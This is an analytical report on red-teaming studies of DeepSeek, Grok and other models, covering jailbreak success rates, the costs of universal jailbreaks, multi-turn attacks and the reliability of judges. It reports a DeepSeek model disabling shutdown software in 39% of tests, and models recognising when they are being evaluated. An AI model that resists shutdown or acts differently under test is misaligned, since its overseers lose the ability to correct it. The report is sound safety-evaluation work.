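CAISI then converts ability into a points scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

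V4 Pro looked better on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose than in CAISI's evaluation, about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI included private tests and chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so its estimate is probably more reliable. By either estimate, V4 Pro was far more capable than R1.

In *Security Stress Test*, a study from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that V4 Pro refused every direct request they tried, but 98% to 100% of their attacks succeeded. That is a Resilience Gap of 98 to 100 points out of 100, using Maple and colleagues' measure of the drop in acceptable responses under attack. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1's unsafe rate rose by 61 points under attack. The two studies used different requests and attacks, so the exact difference between these figures means little, but there is no sign that V4 Pro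 resisted attacks better than R1.

V4 Pro's results count against the idea that capability protects a model from misuse. The model was capable enough to recognise plainly worded harmful requests, and its refusals show that DeepSeek had trained it to turn them down, but neither the capability nor the training was enough under attack. Greater capability may even make misuse easier, because a model that follows complicated instructions well can also follow an attacker's. Results from one model cannot show whether that happened here.

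A more likely explanation is that the two kinds of refusal need different training. A fixed set of examples can teach a model to refuse direct requests, but resisting jailbreaks takes adversarial training, which developers have to keep repeating. A developer that trained thoroughly on direct requests but did little adversarial training would end up with a model like V4 Pro. This also fits DeepSeek's account of R1's training, which mentions harmful questions but not jailbreaks. DeepSeek may have trained V4 Pro the same way, but that is a guess.

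Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official service for developers, so the criticism of CAISI for testing downloaded weights does not apply to their test. If a filter as effective as R1's had protected V4 Pro, most of the attacks should have failed. Either DeepSeek did not use such a filter on this service, or the attacks got past it. A filter might also have blocked some of the direct requests, in which case V4 Pro itself refused fewer of them than it appeared to.

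V4 Pro may also have refused more direct requests because it recognised that it was being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models had become much more likely to notice when they were being evaluated. In one case, V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Test recognition is a poor explanation for the gap, though, because a model that becomes more cautious in tests should also become more cautious when a tester attacks it.

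DeepSeek has since made progress on some other kinds of safety. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 tests of V4.1 Flash-1017, which DeepSeek released in October 2026. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, found it safer than earlier V4 models in several of them, including scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun tested how the model behaves as an agent, so its results do not show whether DeepSeek has fixed V4 Pro's weakness to jailbreaks.

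### The argument from censorship

CAISI also asked the models politically sensitive questions. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US reference models. For V3.1, Ticong gives rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. CAISI was running downloaded copies without DeepSeek's online filter, so the political slant must have been in the weights.

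The models' political answers suggest an argument about DeepSeek's priorities. Skill at mathematics and coding does not make a model agree with a political party, so DeepSeek must have trained its models to answer that way, either by its own choice or because its regulator wanted it to. A company that can train political answers into a model can also train it to resist misuse. On this view, the models' poor jailbreak scores result from DeepSeek's choices rather than a lack of skill.

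Hartford disputes the first step. He argues that a model trained on Chinese data will naturally reflect Chinese perspectives, although he also mentions Chinese censorship law. The difference between languages fits both explanations, because Chinese text is more likely to contain the party's views and a company worried about its regulator would pay most attention to answers in Chinese.

The difference between R1 and R1-0528 is better evidence that DeepSeek trained its models to censor deliberately. In December 2025 CAISI described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, and it had also tested R1. The two models were released only about four months apart, and the Chinese text available for training cannot have changed much in that time. DeepSeek probably made the model more censored in post-training, though selecting different data could have had the same effect. Political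 compliance was also an explicit aim of DeepSeek's online filter, which had eleven safety standards, including one that required answers to follow "local policies, laws, and regulations".

The inference from political answers to jailbreak resistance is weaker. CAISI's political score measures how a model answers ordinary questions. The equivalent safety test would be a direct harmful request, and V4 Pro refused all of those in FAR.AI's tests. The political restrictions would show that DeepSeek can train a model to withstand attacks only if they held up when someone tried to get around them. Dyos found that slightly rewording a question about Tiananmen Square could get past the restrictions in DeepSeek's chatbot, so the censorship may be as fragile as the safety training.

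The political training was not especially thorough either. In Chinese, where R1-0528 was heavily censored, it went along with only about a quarter of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points on average. DeepSeek has not published how much work it put into political answers, so nobody can compare that with the 106,000 safety examples it collected for R1. R1-0528 was both the most censored and the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so neither kind of training clearly took away from the other.

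DeepSeek's censorship shows that it could change how its models answered ordinary questions on subjects it cared about, so a lack of skill is a poor explanation for R1's unsafe answers to a quarter of direct requests. This argument is weaker for jailbreaks. A better test there is whether another company in a similar position has built a more resistant model, and CAISI found signs that the Chinese developer Z.ai had done so with GLM-5.2.

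## Grok: tests of a closed model from an American developer

DeepSeek is Chinese, has less money than the leading American developers and publishes its weights, and any of these differences could explain its poor safety scores. None of them applies to xAI, which makes the Grok models. Elon Musk founded xAI in the United States, and the company kept the weights of all the models discussed here private when it released them. It has since become part of SpaceX, which gained several AI data centres from the merger (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). xAI is younger than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI laboratory, so inexperience could still explain part of a low score.

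Grok was also a strong model. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported that xAI claimed the top scores on leading benchmarks when Musk presented Grok 4 in July 2025. The claimed scores included one on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test that covers many academic subjects.

### Early tests of Grok 3 and Grok 4

Most of the early tests came from companies that sell AI security services, so finding a badly defended model helps them advertise. The tests' methods also differ too much for their results to be combined.

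Adversa AI published *Grok 3 Jailbreak and AI red Teaming* on 18 February 2025, within days of Grok 3's release. Every kind of jailbreak the company tried worked. Adversa called Grok 3's safety measures very weak and suggested that xAI might not have refined them as much as its competitors had, but warned that its test was not an exhaustive ranking. According to Futurism, the testers also got Grok 3 to reveal its whole system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message.

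Users were soon posting dangerous answers they had gotten from Grok. The Daily Dot reported that one user wrote that Grok had given him hundreds of pages of instructions for chemical weapons. Posts like this show that Grok answered, but not how often it would refuse such requests or whether the instructions were correct.

Two days after Grok 4's release, the security company NeuralTrust combined two known attack methods, one of them multi-turn, and tried them on requests it had picked by hand. Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack* reports success rates of 67% for an incendiary weapon, 50% for an illegal drug and 30% for toxins. In one case, Grok 4 gave a harmful answer in the first turn, before the multi-turn part of the attack began.

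Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI models, ran more than 1,600 probes on Grok 4. The model passed 50% of those on security and access control, 39% of those on protecting a company's brand, and 24% in each of two other groups, legal compliance and trust and safety. The published failure counts add up to 1,213 and, combined with the pass rates, imply about 1,700 probes in total, so Grok 4 failed roughly 71%. But that figure includes tests for political and religious bias, and a biased answer about politics is a different kind of failure from instructions for a weapon. The 24% pass rate for trust and safety is closer to the safety scores in other studies.

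SplxAI's *Grok 4 Security Testing* is more useful because SplxAI, another security company, also ran its attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It varied the system prompt too. Without one, its lead researcher said, Grok 4 was "really easy to jailbreak" and gave detailed harmful answers, while GPT-4o kept "a basic grip" on safety. But GPT-4o was a weak baseline, since it scored only 33% for security without a system prompt, according to CyberScoop, and had complied with 86% of the requests in Cisco's earlier test of DeepSeek-R1.

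The system prompt could explain much of the disagreement among tests of Grok 4. A business that buys access through xAI's programming interface (API) can write its own system prompt or leave it out, whereas someone using the Grok website gets xAI's. The testing companies also used different grading criteria. NeuralTrust checked whether an attack reached its goal, while Promptfoo had separate pass criteria for each category. All of these tests found serious weaknesses, but none gives a reliable estimate of how far Grok 4 trailed the best-defended models of its time.

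### xAI's safety work before and after release

There is some evidence besides test scores that xAI put little effort into Grok 4's safety. xAI released the model on 9 July 2025 without the safety report that rivals usually publish with a major model. *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes the reaction, including criticism from a researcher at a rival laboratory who called the decision reckless. The missing report is only indirect evidence, because a company can do safety work without publishing it.

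The timing of xAI's filters is more direct evidence. *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, described how Grok 4 answered harmful requests with little or no trickery. On 15 July its author reported that xAI had added simple keyword filters for some subjects, apparently including chemical and biological weapons and self-harm. The filters stopped none of the methods in the post. The next day the author spoke to a member of xAI's safety staff but saw no further changes. This is one anonymous user's account, but if it is right, xAI released its most capable model without even a basic filter on these subjects and added one six days later.

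On 20 August, six weeks after the model's release, xAI published a safety document, the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). It describes safeguards against requests that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, and against requests involving self-harm or child sexual abuse. It gives separate results for the API and the website.

On the same day, xAI (2025) published a risk management framework acknowledging that, without safeguards, advanced models could make such weapons easier to develop. The company also wrote that monitoring public use of Grok on the social network X and responding rapidly to problems sped up its work on risk. Such monitoring finds failures only after they have happened in public. In July, Grok had posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Holistic AI, a company that sells AI oversight tools, argued that testing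 before release could have prevented this (SiliconANGLE, *Holistic AI report*, 2025).

xAI then began to publish safety documents routinely. It issued a model card for Grok 4.1 in November 2025, and in December xAI (2025) published a new framework that repeated much of the old one's wording on malicious use. xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to test which requests it refused, according to the company's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). Yet in January 2026, the *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) by Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, found that Grok produced harmful content even in its "Kids Mode" and could not reliably tell which users were teenagers.

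Some of Grok's willingness to answer is deliberate. xAI marketed Grok as "unfiltered", and in *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) it wrote that it considers wrongly refusing useful biological work as serious a risk as helping someone misuse biology. A developer with this view would accept some failures on borderline requests to reduce refusals of harmless ones. It is harder to see why it would want a model that explains how to make a chemical weapon, and under xAI's own policies Grok should refuse to do so.

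### Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and off

In May 2026 Cisco published results for Grok 4.1 Fast as part of a study of 15 closed models. Users can switch the model's reasoning on or off. Cisco tested both settings with the same attacks and reported the attack success rate (ASR) for each.

| Reasoning | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| On | 23.98% | 43.47% |
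| Difference (percentage points) | 10.17 | 44.83 |

Chance cannot explain the multi-turn difference. Cisco's multi-turn attacks came from about 97 conversations per model on average, and attacks within one conversation may succeed or fail together. Even if each conversation counts as a single observation, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a chance error, is only

√(0.883 × 0.117 / 97 + 0.435 × 0.565 / 97) ≈ 0.06,

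or 6 points. The measured difference is more than seven times as large.

Both results come from the same developer, with the same country, budget and decision to keep the weights private. Changing a single setting moved Grok's score by more than the differences between many companies' scores. The setting cut successful attacks by half in conversations, but by less than a third in single messages. One possible reason is that a multi-turn attack builds up to the harmful request gradually, so a model that reasons before answering may detect where the conversation is heading. Cisco did not test this explanation.

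The result also makes it less likely that reasoning in general weakens safeguards, which was one suggested explanation for DeepSeek-R1's poor score. But using reasoning when answering is different from training a model to reason. Both settings came from a company that trains its models to reason, so comparing them cannot show whether that training weakened Grok's refusals.

It also does not explain why Grok remained easier to attack than most rivals. With reasoning on, Grok 4.1 Fast still had a higher multi-turn ASR than every other company's model in the study except Google's Gemini 3 Pro. xAI's tolerant approach may account for some of this, because the single-turn prompts that worked best across all the models involved hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, where developers can reasonably set different limits. But that approach cannot account for much of an 88% success rate, which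 was high across all five kinds of multi-turn attack Cisco analysed. Weak adversarial training would explain it better, but Cisco measured how the models behaved and had no information about how much xAI had spent on training them.

Cisco tested the models without system prompts or added filters, so its figures are not the rates that an ordinary Grok user would see. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports xAI's tests of a closely related model, with thinking on and off, using the system prompt from xAI's products. Cisco's results are more relevant to a business building on the bare model, and xAI's to a member of the public. Amy Chang, who co-wrote the Cisco report, argued that "guardrails attenuate risk but do not eliminate it."

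Chang was speaking to Help Net Security, which reports in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that the model's reasoning is off by default. If so, a customer who never changes the setting gets the version that failed twice as often. Reasoning takes more time and computing power, so there is an ordinary commercial reason to leave it off. Leaving it off is still a choice that affects safety, whether or not xAI thought of it that way.

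### Good refusals and a cheap jailbreak

By spring 2026 Grok was good at refusing plainly worded dangerous requests, at least in biology. In May 2026 *RefusalBench* compared 19 models on biological research prompts, 15 of which any model should refuse. Its main score is the share of these dangerous prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero.

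Grok 4.20 had the highest score on appliedscientific's *RefusalBench*. According to the project's results page, it was one of nine models that refused at least 95% of the dangerous prompts, and it refused only 3% of the harmless ones, so it scored at least 92 out of 100. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was also among the nine but refused 91% of the harmless prompts, so it scored at most 9. The benchmark has only fifteen dangerous prompts, but the result fits xAI's stated aims very well. It also shows that a model can refuse few prompts overall without having weak safety tuning.

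The same study found that a model's developer helped predict how often it refused, but its home country did not. The finding about country is weak because only one of the models was European and the American ones varied widely. The finding about developers depends largely on Anthropic, whose models refused far more than others, apparently because of something in its service rather than in the models' weights.

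Grok did much worse when testers searched for a jailbreak. FAR.AI, which had tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to break four leading models. It built a toolkit that automatically recombines known attack techniques, and ran several hundred thousand prompts on chemical, biological, cyber and related threats. It was looking for a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one attack that works on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a subject area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the July results.

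Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak. An attacker could find a universal jailbreak, one that worked in every area, for $58, or one for hacking alone for $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times as much as for Grok. These are the costs of finding an attack, and a skilled attacker could often find one for less.

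Capability explains little of this gap. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) compares several of the same models. On eight of its coding, office and engineering benchmarks, Grok 4.5 averages 40%, GPT-5.6 Sol 44% and Fable 5 50%. xAI chose the benchmarks, and Grok 4.5 was well behind on some of the longest coding tasks, but it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on three of the eight. A difference of this size is unlikely to have made GPT-5.6 Sol hundreds of times as expensive to break.

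FAR.AI concluded that security is now "a choice, not a limit of technology". Its best argument is that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack, for which other developers already use defences. It also attributes the two strongest results to more than a year of steady investment. FAR.AI campaigns for a minimum safety standard, so it has a reason to stress that better protection is achievable, but the two well-defended models support its conclusion. Inexperience is a less convincing excuse for xAI because Google, which has been building AI systems for much longer, also did badly with Gemini.

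By the time of FAR.AI's test, xAI had published several safety documents, including the *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, which has sections on safeguards for hacking and biology, but Grok was still not hard to jailbreak. Published documents are therefore a poor measure of safety effort. The gap between Grok 4.20's refusals and the price of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 resembles the one in V4 Pro, which refused every direct request but could be jailbroken by almost every attack, though the comparison is loose because the two Grok tests used different versions.

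A determined person can also get past the safeguards of Grok's well-funded rivals. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested the four most used AI platforms in spring 2026. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) says investigators got past the safeguards on all four and obtained plans for attacking the electrical grid or building an explosive. *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that this took less than 12 hours on each platform. GAO labelled its results with letters instead of names, so they don't show whether Grok's safeguards were easier to get past than the others'. A test that records only whether an attacker eventually succeeds would also miss most of the difference that FAR.AI found.

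### Grok 4.6 and the biology tests

Grok's clearest improvement came in late summer 2026. BioSecBench-Refusal, a benchmark from the biology software company LatchBio, gives AI agents routine biological tasks and 46 dangerous ones disguised as ordinary research. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reported that in an earlier round, GPT-5.5 and an earlier Grok correctly refused only about 13% of the dangerous tasks in their ordinary form. On 1 September, LatchBio reported that the latest version of Grok 4.6 had the best overall score of any model it had tested. According to xAI, Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the dangerous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. It was the only model above 50% on both.

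LatchBio combines the two rates with a harmonic mean. If r is the share of dangerous tasks refused and c the share of routine tasks completed, the score is

2rc / (r + c).

The harmonic mean of Grok 4.6's two rates is about 62%. This measure stays low if either rate is low, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything. A rival with strict filters may therefore rank below Grok because it blocks too much routine work. Grok 4.6 failed to refuse about two in five of the dangerous tasks. Because there were only 46 of these tasks, the true refusal rate could be about 14 points higher or lower.

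LatchBio's *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* attributes the result mainly to the model's intelligence. Nearly all the refusals came from the model rather than a filter, and Grok often worked out what a task was for by inspecting the attached data. This is some of the best evidence in Grok's history for the capability hypothesis, because a model that knows little biology could not recognise a disguised hazard, however much its developer wanted it to refuse.

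Knowing enough biology was not sufficient to do well on this task, though. LatchBio found that Grok 4.6 scored higher on it than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although the three models performed about equally well on other biology tasks. Earlier versions of Grok 4.6 had also done significantly worse. A model's general knowledge of biology is unlikely to change much between versions released within a few weeks, so xAI probably improved the model's refusals through further safety training. xAI says that it trains Grok to infer the intent behind a task and to refuse in adversarial situations, but it does not say what it changed between the versions.

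This is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of xAI's effort, but it has two weaknesses. LatchBio had already published results from the benchmark, so xAI could have trained Grok on similar tasks without making it much better at refusing other kinds of harmful request. xAI and LatchBio also announced the new scores on the same day, which makes this test less independent than FAR.AI's.

xAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September. It added new safeguards and claimed record scores on LatchBio's benchmark and on HackerBench, which tests whether models block malicious hacking requests, Deutscher reported. Hacking was where FAR.AI had found Grok 4.5 cheapest to break. A repeat of FAR.AI's search on Grok 4.7 would show whether the new safeguards have raised that $24 price or have mainly taught the model to refuse the kinds of request in the benchmarks.

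## Cisco's comparisons of open and closed models from many developers

Most of the tests of DeepSeek and Grok compared one developer's models with a few rivals. Cisco, whose researchers ran the 50-prompt test of DeepSeek-R1, later ran the same attacks on models from many developers. It tested eight open-weight models in 2025 and 15 closed ones in 2026. Its conclusions from the two studies seem to conflict. In 2025 it concluded that a developer's priorities strongly affect how well its models resist attack. In 2026 it concluded that all leading models are weak in long conversations, whatever their developers' priorities.

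### Eight open-weight models

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested one model from each of eight developers. For the single-turn test, they sent each model 1,024 prompts drawn at random from Cisco's private collection. For the multi-turn test, they pursued each of 96 harmful goals with five strategies, such as role-play and gradual escalation, in conversations that averaged 5 to 10 turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, carried out the attacks and judged whether they had worked. The multi-turn test probably involved 499 conversations with each model. The paper gives 499 as the total "across all models", but 96 goals and five strategies already make 480 conversations for a single model.

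| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Google | 1 | 15.33% | 25.86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 21 | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | 106 | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 14 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 671 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 32 | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 70 | 16.70% | 87.02% |
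| Mistral Large-2 | Mistral | 123 | 21.97% | 92.78% |

The average attack success rate (ASR) was 13% for single messages and 64% for conversations. Chang and colleagues explain the jump by the models' inability to keep up their defences over a long exchange. Some of it may simply come from having more chances. If every turn were an independent try with the average single-turn rate, seven turns would succeed at least once with probability

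1 − (1 − 0.1311)^7 ≈ 0.63,

which is almost the measured average. The match is partly luck, because turns in a conversation are not independent and many of them only prepare the ground. Still, a model could show a large rise without being any worse at handling conversations than single messages.

Gemma is the exception when the same calculation is done for each model separately. Seven tries at Gemma's single-turn attack success rate would give 69%, but Cisco measured 26%. For the other seven models, the measured rates were 3 to 25 points higher than predicted.

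The models fall into two groups, with a gap of 25 points between Phi-4 and DeepSeek V3.1. This division holds for all five of Cisco's attack strategies, each of which succeeded 71% to 95% of the time against the four more vulnerable models and 20% to 61% of the time against the four more resistant ones.

The judge's reliability is a more serious worry. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip, on average, when assessing the output of attacks. GPT-3.5 Turbo was not one of the four, but there is little reason to expect better from such an old model.

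However, judging errors could explain the spread in Cisco's results only if they differed greatly from one model to another. A measured ASR always lies between the share of failed attacks that the judge mistakes for successes and the share of real successes that it catches. If those shares were the same for all eight models, the judge must have mistaken no more than about 26% of failed attacks for successes (Gemma's score) and caught at least about 93% of real successes (Mistral's score). Error rates can differ between models, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that judges become less reliable when they move to a model with a different writing style.

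### From technical reports to priorities

Chang and colleagues compared the scores with what developers had written about their models and concluded that "lab priorities significantly influence resilience". Mistral acknowledged that Large-2 "does not have any moderation mechanisms". Meta said developers who build on Llama were "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case". Google described "rigorous safety protocols" for Gemma. The team noted that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not discuss safety or security in their technical reports. It inferred that Mistral, Meta and Alibaba had released capable models expecting others to add the safeguards.

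Documents of this kind are sensible evidence to use because they are separate from the test scores, which avoids a circular argument. The statements from Mistral and Meta are the best evidence of this kind. A company has little reason to play down its own safety work, so it is probably telling the truth when it writes that it has left moderation to others.

A developer's silence about safety is much weaker evidence of its priorities. For DeepSeek V3.1, Chang and colleagues cite a 2024 report on its predecessor, V3, but DeepSeek's later paper on R1 shows that the company was doing some safety work that the V3 report did not cover. Published safety documents can also mislead, since xAI released several for models that remained easy to jailbreak. Cisco did not measure developers' priorities directly, for example by counting safety staff, spending or training examples.

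Cisco also had no fixed rule for sorting the developers, and Meta could have been placed in either group. Chang and colleagues list it with Google, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies that had taken steps against malicious fine-tuning, which means retraining a model to remove its safeguards. On that basis, Meta belongs with the safety-minded developers, and Llama's 87% is a counterexample.

### The results without Gemma

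Gemma is the team's main example of a model whose developer prioritized safety, but it is a poor example because it is so small. It has only 1 billion parameters, while the next-smallest model has 14 billion. A multi-turn attack works only if the target can follow the conversation and then write something harmful. A very small model may lose track of the conversation and give a muddled reply, which a judge would probably count as a failed attack.

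Gemma's other scores do not suggest unusually good safeguards. Its single-turn ASR was above the average and more than twice that of gpt-oss. Attacks that manipulate the context of a request worked on it 33.7% of the time, nearly as often as on Mistral Large-2 (35.8%) and far more often than on gpt-oss (5.1%).

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tested twelve models with single-turn attacks and found that small models were usually easier to jailbreak. In the Qwen family, the ASR fell from 71% for a model with half a billion parameters to 13% for one with 72 billion, and it fell similarly among Llama models. Gemma-2-2B, an older small model from Google, complied with 65% of the jailbreaks. Another 22% of its answers were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance, compared with 6% or less for each of the large models, which supports the idea of muddled replies. Pal ran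 the small models in compressed form on a single machine and used online services for the large ones, so size was not the only difference. But these results make it hard to credit Gemma's low multi-turn score to Google's safety work alone.

Without Gemma, the multi-turn scores still form two groups. The ASR was 40% to 54% for OpenAI's, Zhipu's and Microsoft's models and 80% to 93% for DeepSeek's, Alibaba's, Meta's and Mistral's. All seven have open weights, so openness cannot explain the difference. Both groups include American and Chinese companies. Release dates do not explain the difference either, since Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 both came out in December 2024, and gpt-oss and DeepSeek V3.1 in August 2025.

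How strongly the scores support Cisco's inference depends on which group Meta is in. Chang and colleagues describe Mistral, Meta and Alibaba as leaving safeguards to others, and those three developers' models had the highest multi-turn attack success rates. If the labels had nothing to do with the scores, three models picked at random from seven would take the top three places once in 35 times. If the group is instead the developers that were silent about safety, DeepSeek replaces Meta. That group's models ranked first, third and fourth, and chance would produce a pattern at least that strong about one time in nine. The one-in-35 figure also overstates the evidence, because the team offered its labels as an explanation of scores it already had.

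Model size could also explain the results. Phi-4 and gpt-oss are the smallest models apart from Gemma, and both are in the stronger group. A rank correlation measures how far two orderings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The rank correlation between size and multi-turn ASR is 0.62 for all eight models and 0.43 without Gemma. With so few models, either correlation could be due to chance. GLM-4.5-Air is the best evidence against size as the explanation, because it is larger than Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B but had little more than half their ASR.

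Models of nearly equal size can also differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to jailbreaks. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) measured an overall attack success rate of 62.0% for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and 18.4% for a Llama model with 8 billion. This supports the view that the developer matters and is consistent with Mistral's admission about moderation. Meta's and Mistral's results are far apart here, although Cisco had grouped the two companies together.

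Chang and colleagues propose future tests of several sizes of model from the same developer, which would help to separate the effect of a model's size from that of its developer's priorities. A larger Gemma would be the most useful addition, since it would show whether Google's safety work or the model's small size produced the lowest score in the study. The study's current results support a narrower claim than the one Chang and colleagues made: the two developers that openly left safeguards to others released models that were very easy to break in conversation.

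### Fifteen closed models

In its May 2026 study, Cisco tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with 30,090 single-turn prompts (2,006 per model) and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off had the highest multi-turn ASR, at 88.30%. The table lists eight of the other models. Claude Opus 4.6's single-turn score comes from SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026).

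| Model | Developer | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Nova Micro | Amazon | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | Amazon | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 3.6% | 16.20% | +12.6 |
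| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The two tests rank the models very differently. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest single-turn attack success rate (ASR) of the 15 models and the lowest multi-turn ASR. Its single-turn ASR was three and a half times that of Gemini 3 Pro, but its multi-turn ASR was less than half.

Averaging the two scores hides this. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who announced Cisco's public security leaderboard, write that it weights single-turn and multi-turn resistance equally. Applied to the May figures, that formula gives Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Lite the same score, 54 out of 100. GPT-5.4 would score 86, which is "excellent" on the leaderboard's scale, even though about a quarter of multi-turn attacks on it succeeded.

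All three Nova models resisted attacks better in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test, so the tests must have differed in more than the number of turns. If the requests are the same and the attacks are equally good, extra turns should never make a model harder to break, because an attacker can open the conversation with the best single message. The multi-turn test must have used different requests or weaker attacks.

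Cisco built its prompt collection partly from attacks that had high success rates. Profanity was among the subjects on which single-turn prompts worked best, while the multi-turn goals included murder and bomb threats. A model that readily produces profanity but refuses violent requests would therefore look safer in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mismatch to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

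Amazon's service may also have affected the Nova scores. Cisco added no filters of its own, but Sambamoorthy and colleagues warn that some cloud providers apply filters that testers cannot turn off. Cisco does not say whether Nova had such filters. Nova 2 Lite's first place is uncertain either way, because its 3-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is smaller than the typical chance error, which is about 4 points with about 97 conversations per model.

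This study does include models of different sizes from one developer. GPT-5.4's multi-turn ASR was twice that of the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini (12.18%) and GPT-5.4 Nano (12.61%). The difference is more than twice the typical chance error, so it is probably real. OpenAI's most capable model in the test was not its hardest to break, which is evidence against the idea that capability itself protects a model. But company priorities don't easily explain the result either, unless OpenAI gave its smaller models more protection or trained them differently.

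Closed models did better on average than the open-weight models tested earlier, with a mean multi-turn ASR of 28% compared with 64%. This is weak evidence that closed weights make a model safer, because the closed models were mostly newer and Cisco had changed its prompts. Some closed models also did worse than an open-weight one. Gemini 3 Pro and both versions of Grok had higher multi-turn ASRs than the open-weight gpt-oss.

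### A structural weakness

In a blog post on the 2026 study, Cisco combined the results for open and closed models and called multi-turn vulnerability "a structural property of the current frontier". Cisco added that the weakness is not an artifact of "capability-first development" and remains whether a lab prioritises safety or capability. Cisco seems to be retreating from the 2025 claim about priorities.

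The report's conclusion is more cautious than the blog post, which makes the broader claim about the whole frontier. In the report, Cisco uses "structural" to describe its central result, that single-turn and multi-turn tests produce different rankings and different patterns of failure. Cisco also describes the study as comparative, not causal.

Even the broader claim is compatible with the one from 2025. All the models in both studies failed some multi-turn attacks, but the failure rate among the closed models ranged from 8% to 88%, so safety effort could still matter a great deal. The blog post makes both points. It reports that models with a wide gap between their single-turn and multi-turn scores tended to come from labs that publicly emphasise capability, while those with a narrow gap tended to come from labs that emphasise safety.

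"Structural" suggests a cause that developers cannot easily remove, but neither study tested for one. The weakness could be just as widespread if all the developers had trained their models mainly on single messages, and in that case more training on conversations could reduce it. Calling the weakness structural also serves the interests of Cisco, which sells protection for other companies' models. But Chang told Help Net Security that the base model "sets the floor on what any production system can achieve", so she evidently thinks developers' own work still matters.

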